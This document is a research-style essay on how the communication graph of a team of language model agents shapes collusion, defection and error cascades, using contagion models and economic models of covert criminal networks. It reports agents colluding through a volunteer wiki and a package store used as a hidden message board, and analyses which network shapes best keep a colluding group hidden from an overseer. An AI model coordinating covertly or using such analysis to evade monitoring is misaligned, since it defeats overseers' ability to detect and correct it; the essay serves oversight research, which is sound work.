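# How Communication Graph Structure Shapes Covert Coordination in Teams of Language Model Agents

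## Communication graphs and three ways a team of agents can go wrong

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, using software tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, describes the steps as a loop: the model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software turns the model's written output into actions, such as editing a file, and returns the results to the model as new input.

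In a multi-agent system, or team, several agents run at once and each can affect what the others do or know. Builders use teams to divide large jobs and to have one agent check another's work. Some builders route all messages through one coordinator, while others let every agent message every other agent. A communication graph, or topology, represents the agents as nodes and the channels between them as edges. The safety question is whether the graph's shape changes how often agents conspire, fail to do what other agents rely on them to do, or pass on mistakes, and whether some shapes make a team easier for people to oversee.

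### What an edge is made of

In a running system, an edge is a path by which one agent's text reaches another agent's input. A language model's next output depends on its training and its context, which is the text it is given at that moment, so an agent can influence a teammate only by changing that text. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore places an edge from agent j to agent i when agent i's context includes agent j's output. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, uses nearly the same rule. Reid and colleagues use a broader definition that counts any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and write. The broader definition suits the study of covert coordination better because agents can influence each other through things that nobody thinks of as messages.

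The simplest way to make an edge is to paste one agent's answer into another agent's prompt. In *RADAR* (2026), a method for generating communication graphs automatically, each agent's prompt contains the task, other agents' responses and retrieved knowledge. Each response in the prompt therefore corresponds to an edge from the agent that wrote it to the agent that receives the prompt.

A message tool gives agents more choice over whom they write to. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run "agent teams" in which every member has a mailbox file and can write to any other member by name. The recipient is told that the message came from another Claude session, not the user. In one operating mode, a classifier reviews each message before delivery, so an edge of this type can have a checkpoint.

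Claude Code also offers a more centralized arrangement, where a main agent (the orchestrator) starts subagents for bounded tasks. Each subagent works in its own context and reports a summary of its findings. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this design for most uses but describes the orchestrator as an information bottleneck. If a security subagent finds a flaw that matters to another subagent's work, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. Critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

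Finally, agents can share a board, which is a database, folder or document where they post findings and read what others have posted. They don't have to address a post to anyone, and agents that join later can still read it. A board therefore indirectly connects all the agents that use it.

### Seven agents, five graphs

Suppose seven agents build an online shop: a planner and six specialists who handle the database, payments, page layout, testing, security and documentation. In a star, the planner is the hub, and each specialist exchanges messages only with it. In a ring, each agent talks to two neighbours in a closed loop; cutting one channel turns the ring into a chain. In a hierarchy, or tree, each agent talks to one superior and to its own subordinates. Here the planner directs two specialists, each of whom directs two more. In a complete graph, every agent can message every other directly.

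The table below shows the number of channels in each graph. A path is the number of channels on the shortest route between two agents, and the average path is taken over all 21 pairs.

| Graph of seven agents | Channels | Longest path | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 6 | 2 | 1.71 |
| Ring | 7 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Chain | 6 | 6 | 2.67 |
| Two-level binary tree | 6 | 4 | 2.29 |
| Complete | 21 | 1 | 1.00 |

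In the star, the six pairs that include the planner are one step apart, and the other fifteen are two steps apart. The average distance is therefore (6 × 1 + 15 × 2) / 21, or about 1.71.

The star, the chain and the tree all use six channels, the minimum needed to connect seven agents, but their path lengths differ considerably. Each extra step gives an agent another chance to drop, distort or correct the message. The star keeps paths short by sending all traffic between specialists through the planner. An overseer can therefore monitor that traffic in one place, but a faulty planner can mislead everyone. In the complete graph, only 6 of the 21 channels involve the planner, and the other 15 connect specialists directly. The difference in the number of channels grows with team size. With twenty agents, a star has 19 channels and a complete graph has 190.

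*ST-EVO* (2026) applies these shapes to well-known software for building agent teams, classing MetaGPT and ChatDev, which pass work along a sequence of specialised roles, as chains and AutoGen as a star. The names for the shapes vary between studies, however. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), which compares teams of five agents, uses "mesh" for a graph in which each agent receives the responses of three of the other four, whereas Xie and colleagues use the word for their decentralized setting in general. Comparing results across studies therefore requires checking which agents could read messages from which others.

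### Collusion, defection and error cascades

Collusion means that two or more agents coordinate for an aim that conflicts with the team's task or rules. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, September 2026), Sydney Von Arx and colleagues describe agents that identified themselves as belonging to OpenAI. The agents had questions to answer by searching the web, and they shared the answers with one another on a small German wiki run by volunteers. Reid and colleagues distinguish three forms of collusion. In explicit collusion, agents communicate openly about strategy. In steganographic collusion, they hide signals in channels or messages that look innocent. In tacit collusion, they converge on a forbidden pattern just by observing each other's actions, so cutting message channels would not stop it as long as those actions stay visible.

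A single agent is enough for defection, which means taking a private gain or a safe option at the expense of joint cooperation. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studies defection with the Stag Hunt, a game in which four hunters must work together to catch a stag. Each agent earns 10 points if all four choose the stag. An agent that chooses a hare always earns 3 points, and an agent that chooses the stag earns nothing if anyone else chooses a hare. If only one agent chooses a hare, it earns 7 points less than it would have if all four had chosen the stag, and each of the others earns 10 less.

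An error cascade does not require a conflict of interest. One agent produces something false or harmful, and others adopt it until it changes the team's result. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, describe a team assigned to build a file transfer tool. A reviewing agent asked for a check on incomplete files. The testing agent instead added tests for an unrelated square function, and these were accepted as correct in the next review.

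Xie and colleagues offer a way to measure such a process. They follow a single false claim and say that an agent has adopted it if the agent's output either implies the claim or would collapse without it; quoting the claim in order to reject it does not count. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, the coverage of a team of n agents is the average

S(t) = (s_1(t) + … + s_n(t)) / n.

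The team has reached a "false consensus" when S(t) stays above a preset threshold for a set number of rounds. If three of the seven agents in the online shop have certainly adopted a false claim and the other four certainly have not, coverage is 3/7, or about 0.43. An attacker can start a cascade by planting one error, but the agents that pass it on are not colluding, because they are not coordinating toward a conflicting aim.

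These outcomes differ in how much they depend on secrecy. A cascade need not be covert. In the file-transfer example, the reviewer's request and the irrelevant tests were both in a shared message pool. A cascade can still be hard to trace, because a claim's wording and meaning shift as agents restate it. Collusion is usually covert, because an overseer who sees it can step in, though the agents may hide it only by using an obscure part of the public internet. Defection can be covert or open. El Mir and colleagues use what they call Byzantine agents, which announce "stag" and then choose the hare, but every player sees all the choices after the round, so the deception stays hidden for one round at most.

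The same edge can carry a correction, a mistake or a secret agreement, because all three are text and any text in the receiving model's context can affect its next output. Distinguishing true statements from false ones, or honest requests from coded ones, depends on the agents at either end and any checks between them, not on the channel.

There is evidence that messages between agents can both reduce errors and spread them. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, scored the factual errors in answers passed along chains of agents. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Xie and colleagues planted single errors in six widely used frameworks and saw them spread through the team. These results can both be right, because the first study measured the overall level of error and the second tracked one chosen claim.

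### The designed graph and the actual graph

The designed graph consists of the channels the builder intended, and the actual graph consists of the channels the agents use. A side channel is one that some agents use but the rest of the team or the overseer does not see.

The two graphs can differ without any misconduct. Claude Code's subagents report only to the main agent, forming a star. But if the user has switched on agent teams, any subagent Claude names normally starts as a teammate, without the user being asked to confirm. Claude sometimes names subagents unprompted so that it can message them later, so Anthropic warns that "teams can form even when you didn't ask for one". With a lead and six helpers, this increases the number of channels from 6 in the star to 21 in the complete graph.

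Other systems deliberately change the graph as they run. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a group's plans will fail, then opens a temporary channel among the agents concerned, which may expand to include others.

Edges can also appear where the design has none. Reid and colleagues' mid-2026 consultation with Australian industry found that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately outside coding, but that agents working for different employees might interact through shared documents, calendars or codebases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that the company had meant to keep isolated used a software package store as a message board. Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents using it in one week of July at about 1,200.

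Researchers can try to reconstruct the actual graph from records. Xie and colleagues use logs that show where messages went or which outputs entered which contexts. Liu and colleagues use a language model to search transcripts for signs that one agent directs another, uses its work, gives it feedback or reads from a common pool. Each proposed relation must cite specific passages, and a rule-based program checks the citations. They then checked whether the recovered graph type matched the one the framework declared. This is a fair test of whether transcripts reveal the design, but it doesn't show whether the method would find a side channel that never appears in the transcript.

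Agents' behaviour depends on what the builder tells them about the graph as well as on the graph itself. In one version of the Stag Hunt experiment, four agents were arranged in a ring, and each was told that it could see only its two neighbours' messages. All four chose the stag in just 5 percent of rounds. In another version, the software withheld the same messages without telling the agents, and all four chose the stag in every round. The second prompt also left out the number of players, so disclosure of the graph may not explain the whole difference.

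### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical and economic models make it possible to vary the graph while holding everything else fixed. A contagion model, for example, can identify the threshold above which an error keeps spreading on a given graph. Such a result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how agents behave. Xie and colleagues assume that each agent carrying the error makes one independent attempt per round to pass it along each outgoing edge, and that one successful attempt is enough for the receiving agent to adopt it. A team whose members accept an error only from a majority would need a different model.

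Studies of human groups document real conspiracies and organisations, but language models respond to their neighbours somewhat differently from people. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) tested whether agents, like human groups, perform better in networks with shorter paths. The effect appeared in the total earnings of some agents but not in the final round, and the agents copied their neighbours at substantially higher rates than people did. One sentence in the prompt about how to begin changed the group's earnings more than three times as much as the full range of graphs did.

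Controlled experiments come closest to showing how the graph affects teams of language model agents, provided that only the graph changes. This is hard to arrange. In *Corrupting Ties*, every team has five agents running on the same model, but teams with a complete or mesh graph decide by majority vote, while in a star, chain or ring one agent makes the final decision. A difference between the star and complete graphs could therefore come from the decision rule as well as the graph.

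Records of working systems avoid some of this artificiality but allow weaker comparisons. Across 851 transcripts, Liu and colleagues found a link between graph type and type of failure that was far too strong to be due to chance. But different graphs tend to come with different software and different tasks, which could also explain the link. The team therefore ran all four of its graph types within a single piece of software, producing 408 further transcripts, and reports broadly the same pattern. Individual incidents show what agents can do outside experiments, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens, and investigators can study only the cases that come to light.

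To test monitoring, researchers plant misconduct in a team of agents and measure how much of it a monitor catches. They know exactly what the monitor should find, which they wouldn't know in a real incident, but planted misconduct may be easier to spot than real misconduct. Reid and colleagues also point out that, although evaluation in general can show that a capability exists, it cannot establish that one is missing when the system being evaluated has an incentive to hide it.

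## Mathematical models of how errors and behaviours spread on a graph

A contagion model gives each agent a rule for changing state, such as starting to repeat a false claim, and tracks how the change spreads across a graph. In a simple contagion, contact with one changed agent can be enough to change another. In a complex contagion, an agent changes only after several of its contacts, or a set share of them, have changed. Predictions about which graphs are dangerous for a team of agents can differ depending on which rule the agents follow.

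### Simple contagion

The standard model of simple contagion comes from the study of diseases that people can catch more than once. When it is applied to a team of agents, a carrier of an error passes it along each of its channels at a transmission rate β and drops it at a recovery rate μ, for example after checking the claim against a source. An agent that has dropped the error can pick it up again. The ratio β/μ is the average number of times a carrier transmits the error along one channel before dropping it.

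Let p_i be the probability that agent i carries the error, and let a_ij be 1 if agents i and j share a channel and 0 if they do not. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) shows that, if the states of neighbouring agents are independent of each other, then

dp_i/dt = β(1 − p_i)(a_i1 p_1 + … + a_in p_n) − μp_i.

The first term is the rate at which agent i picks up the error from its contacts, and the second is the rate at which it drops it. Treating neighbours as independent is known as a mean-field approximation. While the error is rare, 1 − p_i is close to 1, which leaves a linear system. Its fastest-growing solution grows at the rate βλ − μ, where λ is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of a_ij values. The error therefore dies out when

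β/μ < 1/λ.

The textbook *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) credits this condition to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti, Wang and Faloutsos, and notes that the condition depends on the graph only through its spectral radius.

The spectral radius measures how fast the number of routes through a graph multiplies with each step. In a ring, every agent can pass the error to two others, so the radius is 2. In a complete graph of seven agents, it is 6. In the star, the planner reaches six specialists but each specialist reaches only the planner, so the number of routes grows sixfold every two steps and the radius is √6, or about 2.45. In the two-level tree, the radius is also 2.

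The thresholds for β/μ are therefore 0.50 for the ring and the tree, 0.41 for the star and 0.17 for the complete graph. If the ratio is 0.3, the condition guarantees that an error dies out in the ring, tree and star, but not in the complete graph. As teams grow, the ring's threshold stays at 0.50 while those of the star and complete graph fall, reaching 0.23 and 0.05 with twenty agents.

### What the approximation leaves out

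Neighbouring agents are not independent. When a specialist gets an error from the planner, the planner probably still carries it, so some of the specialist's transmissions have no effect. The mean-field equation includes these transmissions and therefore overstates the spread. Van Mieghem (2014) shows in *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* that 1/λ is a lower bound on the exact threshold. The bound is close for the complete graph and less accurate for the star. It also holds if agents can never pick up an error again after dropping it, because permanent correction cannot increase the spread.

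In a finite team, the error always disappears eventually, because all the carriers happen to drop it. The graph affects how long this takes. Seven agents have only 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of states, so the exact model is easy to solve. Suppose β/μ is 0.5, which is above the threshold for both the star and the complete graph, and one specialist starts with the error. In the complete graph, the error survives for an average of 18.6 recovery times, where one recovery time is the average time a single agent takes to drop it. In the star, it survives for an average of only 1.7 recovery times, because two times out of three the specialist drops the error before passing it to the planner. If the planner starts with the error instead, the average in the star is 2.6.

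For a small team, then, the spectral condition is better for ruling out a lasting error than for predicting one. An error should fade quickly below the threshold, but it may also fade quickly slightly above it, especially in a star.

### Complex contagion

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each agent changes when the fraction of its contacts that have changed reaches its threshold, and it never changes back. Watts calls an agent with k contacts vulnerable if its threshold is at most 1/k, because a single changed contact is then enough to change it. A small seed can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that extends through the network.

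Large cascades are therefore possible only at intermediate levels of connectivity. With too few channels, the network is split into separate pieces, and with too many, one changed contact is too small a share of a node's contacts to change its behaviour. Near the upper limit of this range, most seeds spread little, but a few set off very large cascades. A densely connected system can therefore withstand many small shocks before a similar-looking one spreads widely.

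Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, define a contagion as complex if it requires exposure to more than one source, however often the first source repeats itself. In a simple contagion, repeated exposure to one carrier can be enough. If each exposure succeeds with probability P, then at least one of E exposures succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E, even when they all come from the same carrier. One reason they give for needing several sources is credibility, since people are less likely to dismiss a surprising story as an invention if they hear it from several others.

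They also distinguish thresholds defined as a fraction of contacts from those defined as a number of contacts. Contacts who have not changed count against a change under a fractional threshold but have no effect under a numerical one. An agent with six silent teammates and one insistent one would behave quite differently under the two assumptions.

### The same seven agents under three rules

Under a "half rule", an agent changes when at least half of its contacts have changed. In the ring, each agent has two contacts, so one changed neighbour is enough, and a single seed converts the whole team in three rounds. In the complete graph, each agent has six contacts and changes only after at least three of them have, so one or two seeds convert nobody. Three seeds convert the other four agents in a single round, which would give an overseer little warning.

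In the star, the outcome depends on where the seed is. A seeded planner converts every specialist, because it is their only contact. A seeded specialist converts nobody, because it is only one of the planner's six contacts. In the tree, a seeded middle manager converts both of its subordinates and the root, which has only two contacts. The spread stops there because the root is only one of the other manager's three contacts. A seeded root converts nobody for the same reason.

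Under a "two-contact rule", instead of the half rule, an agent changes once any two of its contacts have changed. Two seeds then convert everyone in the complete graph, but at most one more agent in each of the other graphs. Specialists in the star can never change because they have only one contact.

The table sets the three rules side by side. The counts of changed agents include the seeds.

| Graph of seven agents | Spectral radius | Simple contagion: threshold for β/μ | Half rule: agents changed from one seed | Two-contact rule: most agents changed from two seeds |
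|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.85 | 0.54 | 7 | 3 |
| Ring | 2.00 | 0.50 | 7 | 3 |
| Two-level binary tree | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4 from a middle manager, otherwise 1 | 3 |
| Star | 2.45 | 0.41 | 7 from the hub, otherwise 1 | 3 |
| Complete | 6.00 | 0.17 | 1 | 7 |

The complete graph is the most exposed to simple contagion and to the two-contact rule, but it is the hardest to convert under the half rule. The ring and the chain are among the safest graphs for simple contagion, yet a single seed anywhere converts them under the half rule, so no ranking of these graphs holds for every rule of spread. Advice to use fewer channels is therefore sound for an error that a single message can pass on, but not for one that agents accept only when a large enough share of their contacts hold it.

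The rule also determines what spreads between groups. Centola and Macy study a ring in which each agent talks to its two nearest neighbours on either side. One extra channel across the ring gives a simple contagion a shortcut. A complex contagion that requires two sources can't use that channel, because the agent at the far end would have only one changed contact. Such a contagion needs at least three channels between the same two neighbourhoods. By this logic, connecting two sub-teams through a single liaison would contain a complex contagion but not a simple one.

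This protection is fragile, though. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long-distance channels instead speed up the spread when agents sometimes adopt below their threshold. Language models usually produce their outputs with some randomness, so a builder should not count on a threshold being strict.

### Enough channels to be accurate, few enough to contain errors

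Builders connect agents because they expect them to gain from each other's work, but errors can spread through the same channels. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) ask when a graph can have enough channels for accuracy but few enough to stop an error from multiplying.

For the accuracy requirement, they assume that each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its contacts, with ties broken at random. They also assume that the answers are independent and that each is correct with the same probability p, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, adding contacts never reduces accuracy, so any accuracy target the team can reach requires a minimum number of contacts per agent, k*.

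For the requirement on errors, they follow one false claim through four states. An agent may not have met the claim, may have received it without repeating it, may be repeating it as true, or may have rejected it and still have the correction available. Agents can also lose a correction and become susceptible again. Let τ be the average number of times a carrier exposes each contact before being corrected. Let q be the probability that an exposed agent is not already protected by a correction, multiplied by the probability that it adopts the claim instead of rejecting it. Each carrier then produces an average of qτ new carriers per channel, and the growth factor for the whole graph is

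R = qτλ.

An error introduced into the team initially multiplies if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. This is the same spectral condition, with separate parameters for the effects of verification (which lowers q) and fast correction (which lowers τ).

The two requirements meet in a short proof. A graph's spectral radius is never smaller than its average number of contacts per agent, which is never smaller than the minimum. Every graph that meets the accuracy target therefore has R of at least qτk*. If qτk* is 1 or more, no graph can meet both requirements. If it is less than 1, the best choice is a graph in which every agent has exactly k* contacts, provided that a connected graph of this kind exists. Among graphs that give each agent the same number of contacts k, the acceptable range is

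k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ).

In Niu and colleagues' example, 32 agents are each right 65 percent of the time, and reaching the target of 90 percent requires each agent to have at least 16 contacts. With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, the spectral radius must also stay below 25, and a graph can meet both requirements. If q doubles to two thirds, the limit drops to 12.5 and no graph can meet both.

The seven-agent team shows what the theorem leaves out. Suppose each agent is right 80 percent of the time and the target accuracy is 85 percent. An agent with one contact gains nothing, because every disagreement is a tie. With two contacts, its accuracy rises to about 90 percent, so k*, the minimum number of contacts needed to reach the target, is 2. The star, the chain and the tree fail because each contains agents with only one contact. If qτ is 0.2, the complete graph also fails because its R is 1.2, which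 is above 1, and only the ring passes.

But the theorem requires every agent to reach the target. In a star, the planner may be the only agent that has to be right. Combining seven answers would make it about 97 percent accurate, and the star's R is only 0.49, so the star would satisfy both aims for a team that delegates work and decides centrally. The independence assumption is also doubtful, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge. Agents that run on the same model can share its mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't remove a mistake that most voters share.

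The result also depends on whether each carrier has a fixed amount of communication per contact or a fixed total to divide among its contacts. With a fixed total, adding contacts weakens each channel, and Niu and colleagues prove that R is the same for every graph in which each agent can send to at least one other. A complete graph is then no worse than a ring at the start of an outbreak, although the final reach can still differ. Pasting an agent's full answer into every teammate's prompt is closer to a fixed amount per contact, while an agent that has time to write only a few messages is closer to a fixed total.

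To see how sharp the boundary at R = 1 is, Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 cascades in teams of 32 and counted a cascade as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim. With fixed exposure per channel and q at one third, the outbreak rate rose with connectivity, from 4.6 percent at R = 0.64 to 19.6 percent at R = 1.20. Outbreaks therefore remained unlikely after R crossed 1.

They also tested six copies of the language model grok-4.3 on 36 fictional tasks. In each task, one agent started with a false answer, and the agents were connected in a ring, a graph where each agent had four contacts, or a complete graph. On average, 0.67 immediate neighbours adopted the answer in the ring, 1.33 in the four-contact graph and 1.67 in the complete graph. In the 12 tasks that continued to the end, the false answer reached 20 percent of the other agents in the ring and 33 percent in both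 denser graphs.

This result supports the theory less than it may appear to. Each prompt displayed a reliability score for the agent's own source and a score of 0.80 for the false report. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever had the higher score and answered "unsure" when the scores were equal. Only two of the six agents had sources that scored below 0.80, so on average one third of the exposed neighbours adopted the false answer in every graph. The experiment confirms that more channels expose more agents, but it doesn't measure how readily agents believe each other without such scores. Each agent also decided only once, when the claim first reached it, so the experiment could not show whether further contacts would have changed its answer. It also did not test the accuracy requirement.

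### Which rule do language model agents follow?

Niu and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues in their model of error cascades, assume that one carrier can convert an agent, but direct measurements suggest that this is often wrong. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found that an agent's probability of reversing its opinion typically follows an S-shaped curve as peer pressure increases. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found the same shape when they told small language models how many of ten peers accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. On such a curve, the first few contacts have little effect and later ones have much more, as in complex contagion.

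However, the position of the curve varies widely. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's main model, a plausible claim had a 50 percent chance of adoption when about 3 expert peers or 9.4 unreliable ones supported it. One peer was enough when the prompt described the agent as credulous, but no number of peers was enough when it described the agent as highly sceptical. Changing the prompt can therefore move the same model from simple contagion to complex contagion, or to immunity.

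Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, find that agents respond to neither the number nor the share of their contacts alone. They told an agent that m of the k accounts it followed had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post too, repeating each combination 200 times. The agent almost never shared a post when 2 of 10 contacts had, but it did so between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. With more contacts, the tipping point rose in number but fell as a share, from about 6 contacts out of 20 to between 12 and 18 out of 152.

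Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time, compared with at most 23 percent for the other three posts. On a sparse random network where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post spread from 1.6 percent of agents to about 73 percent, while the reach of the other posts grew only gradually as the initial group of sharers got larger. With the same model and graph, the gun post therefore spread by something close to simple contagion, and the other posts by something close to complex contagion.

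These measurements also predicted the outcomes of full simulations with 1,000 agents, including the seed size at which most cascades tipped. Applying a single average curve to every agent gave wrong predictions, and the error grew as the number of contacts became more unequal across agents. Among the seven-agent graphs, this would matter most for the star, where the planner has six contacts and everyone else has one. This also complicates Banerjee and Moghaddas's finding that, in simulations with 30 agents, a claim reached 67 percent of a clustered network but only 43 percent of a random one with the same number of channels. The theory of complex contagion predicts that difference, but their simulation converted each agent's share of believing neighbours into a number out of ten, which assumes that only the share matters.

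The effect of the graph can also differ between models. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word, using response probabilities taken from four language models. They then added agents that always insisted on a different word, and measured how many it took to overturn an established choice. With insistent agents placed at random, GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations were easier to overturn on a sparse network than on a complete one. Llama 3.1 populations were easier to overturn on the complete network when the established word was the one they preferred. The placement of the insistent agents had a more consistent effect. On the most unequal network, the median share needed was 3 percent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent with random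 placement and 35 percent when they held the least-connected positions. Placement matters similarly on the star under the half rule, where seeding the hub alone has the effect that would otherwise require seeding three specialists.

A builder could measure the rule for a particular team in the same way. In the seven-agent graphs, agents have one, two, three or six contacts, which gives 12 combinations of changed and total contacts to test. At 200 trials each, that is 2,400 short queries per message. Agents respond to the number of changed contacts if three out of six have the same effect as three out of three, and to the share if three out of six have the same effect as one out of two. Sending a claim three times from one teammate, and then once from each of three teammates, would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of multiple sources. The queries should contain the kind of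 messages the agents normally exchange, since reading a colleague's argument may have a different effect from reading a count of supporters.

The builder would also have to measure how agents drop a claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas did this by telling agents that they already held the belief and asking whether they would keep it. In their simulations, they gradually added agents that never gave up the belief until the whole population had adopted it, then gradually reduced the number of these agents. The whole population still kept the belief. A threshold measured only on agents that have not adopted a claim would therefore reveal little about how hard the claim is to remove.

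## Economic models of secret cooperation and of collusion with supervisors

Economists assume that each party chooses what to do based on its goals and how it expects others to respond, whereas in a contagion model an agent changes because its contacts have changed. This assumption suits collusion, where the parties want to coordinate without getting caught. However, economists built these models for criminal groups and firms, and some of their assumptions about payment, lasting identity and fear of punishment do not carry over easily to software agents.

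### Secrecy against ease of communication

Members of a secret group need to communicate, but an investigator who finds one member can follow that member's channels to others. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, ask which connected graph strikes the best balance. Hamers, Husslage and Lindelauf (2019), in *Coöperatieve speltheorie en terroristische netwerken*, set out the formulas. For a group of n members, ease of communication is

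I = n(n − 1)/T,

where T is the sum of the shortest path lengths, counting each pair of members twice. I is therefore one divided by the average path. It equals 1 in a complete graph and 0.58 in the seven-agent star, where the average path is 1.71.

To define secrecy, suppose an investigator detects one member, and that each member is equally likely to be the one. Each of that member's contacts is then exposed with probability p, the link detection probability. A member with d contacts exposes itself and, on average, pd others. In a graph with m channels, the expected share of the group that stays hidden is

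S = (n² − n − 2pm)/n².

The best graph maximises the product I × S. This criterion comes from John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, with secrecy and communication treated as the interests of two negotiators.

The table below applies these formulas to the seven-agent graphs. For example, in the star with p = 0.2, S is (42 − 2.4)/49 = 0.81, and the product is 0.58 × 0.81 = 0.47. The last column uses a different assumption about exposure, explained below.

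| Graph of seven agents | Ease of communication | Secrecy, p = 0.2 | Product, p = 0.2 | Secrecy, p = 0.8 | Product, p = 0.8 | Product if well-connected agents are easier to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ring | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Chain | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Two-level binary tree | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
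| Complete | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Lindelauf and colleagues proved that, for groups of any size, the complete graph is best when p is below 1/2 and the star is best when p is above 1/2.

A short argument shows why. Two members without a direct channel are at least two steps apart, so T is at least 2n(n − 1) − 2m. Writing N for n(n − 1) and x for 2m, the product therefore cannot exceed

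(N/n²) × (N − px)/(2N − x).

This limit rises with the number of channels when p is below 1/2 and falls when p is above 1/2. The group should therefore use either every possible channel or as few as it can. The star connects everyone with the fewest possible channels, and it reaches the limit because no two of its members are more than two steps apart.

The result depends on giving secrecy and communication equal weight. One can model a group that cares more about secrecy by raising S to a power above 1 before multiplying. With seven agents and p = 0.2, the star scores higher than the complete graph once that power exceeds about 3.3.

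It also depends on every member being equally easy to detect. Hamers and colleagues regard this as realistic for the early phase of an operation, when members are passive. Later, members who handle more information become more visible. In the formula in *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019), a member's chance of being the one detected is proportional to its number of contacts plus one, and detection exposes all of those contacts. The star's planner then has a 7 in 19 chance of being the one detected, which would expose everybody.

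The ring is the best of the five graphs under this assumption. A ring of six agents does even better, at 0.30, if the seventh agent has channels to two opposite members. This fits Lindelauf and colleagues' general finding that the best structure is a reinforced ring or a wheel. In their simulations with 25 and 40 members, the best graphs they found were made up of cells.

These differences may help explain a disagreement that Everton and Cunningham describe in *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment*. Some researchers expect secrecy to make networks sparse and decentralized, while others expect it to make them dense and centralized. The model can favour a star, a complete graph or a ring, depending on how easily an investigator can trace channels and whether central members stand out.

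The best network also depends on the designer's aim. In *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020), a leader designs the network and then chooses where in it to hide. Two of the best designs are a cycle and a core-periphery network in which half the members each have a single contact in the core. The second design gives the leader the lowest chance of discovery possible in any connected graph.

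In a team of software agents, p depends partly on the overseer's records. If the overseer keeps every message and reads all the traffic of any agent it catches, p is close to 1 for the recorded channels, so a colluding group does better with few such channels. The model does not cover shared boards. An investigator who found the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board could read their posts without first catching any of the agents.

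### How enforcement changes the structure

In that model the chance of detection is fixed. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) also examines how the authorities should investigate when the group will reorganize in response. Each member has information that could incriminate them, such as their identity or location. If Ann gives hers to Bob, he can punish her for not cooperating, which makes her more reliable. But if the authorities catch Bob, they also find Ann.

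A 2006 draft of the paper illustrates the choice with four agents. The group gains 1 for each agent that entrusts its information to another and loses 2 for each agent detected. The authorities detect A and B with probability 1/4 each, and C and D with probability β each, where β is at least 1/4. If A gives its information to B, the group's expected loss rises by 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, because the extra loss occurs only when the authorities catch B and would otherwise have missed A. The gain of 1 is larger, so A and B should exchange information.

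C can then give its information either to D or to one of the linked pair, A and B. Giving it to D brings an expected loss of 2β(1 − β). Giving it to A or B brings an expected loss of 7/8 × (1 − β), because the authorities find that pair with probability 7/16. When β is below 7/16, choosing D gives the smaller loss, and the group forms two separate cells. At β = 0.3, for example, the loss is 0.42 with D and 0.61 with the pair. When β is above 7/16, choosing the pair gives the smaller loss, and A and B become a hub. At β = 0.6, the loss is 0.35 with the pair and 0.48 with D.

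The general model gives a similar pattern. When members face similar risks, the best structure is either separate pairs or no exchange of information. When the risks differ enough, it is a hierarchy with the one or two safest members at the hub and the most exposed members linked to them. Members with intermediate risk may form separate pairs, which survive if the authorities catch the hub.

An authority that watches everyone equally can therefore push a group into cells. Equal scrutiny is the best policy if it stops members from exchanging information. But if it leads them to form cells, Baccara and Bar-Isaac show that the authority does better by leaving one member unwatched and watching the rest equally. The group then forms a hierarchy around the unwatched member and cooperates less than it would have in cells.

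They also study detection that depends on members' actions, such as a search for drug deals. A group may respond by keeping its hub out of all illegal activity, so that the hub stays undetected while still holding the others to their agreement. An authority cannot use this kind of detection when the group's daily work looks legitimate, as in a cartel that produces ordinary goods.

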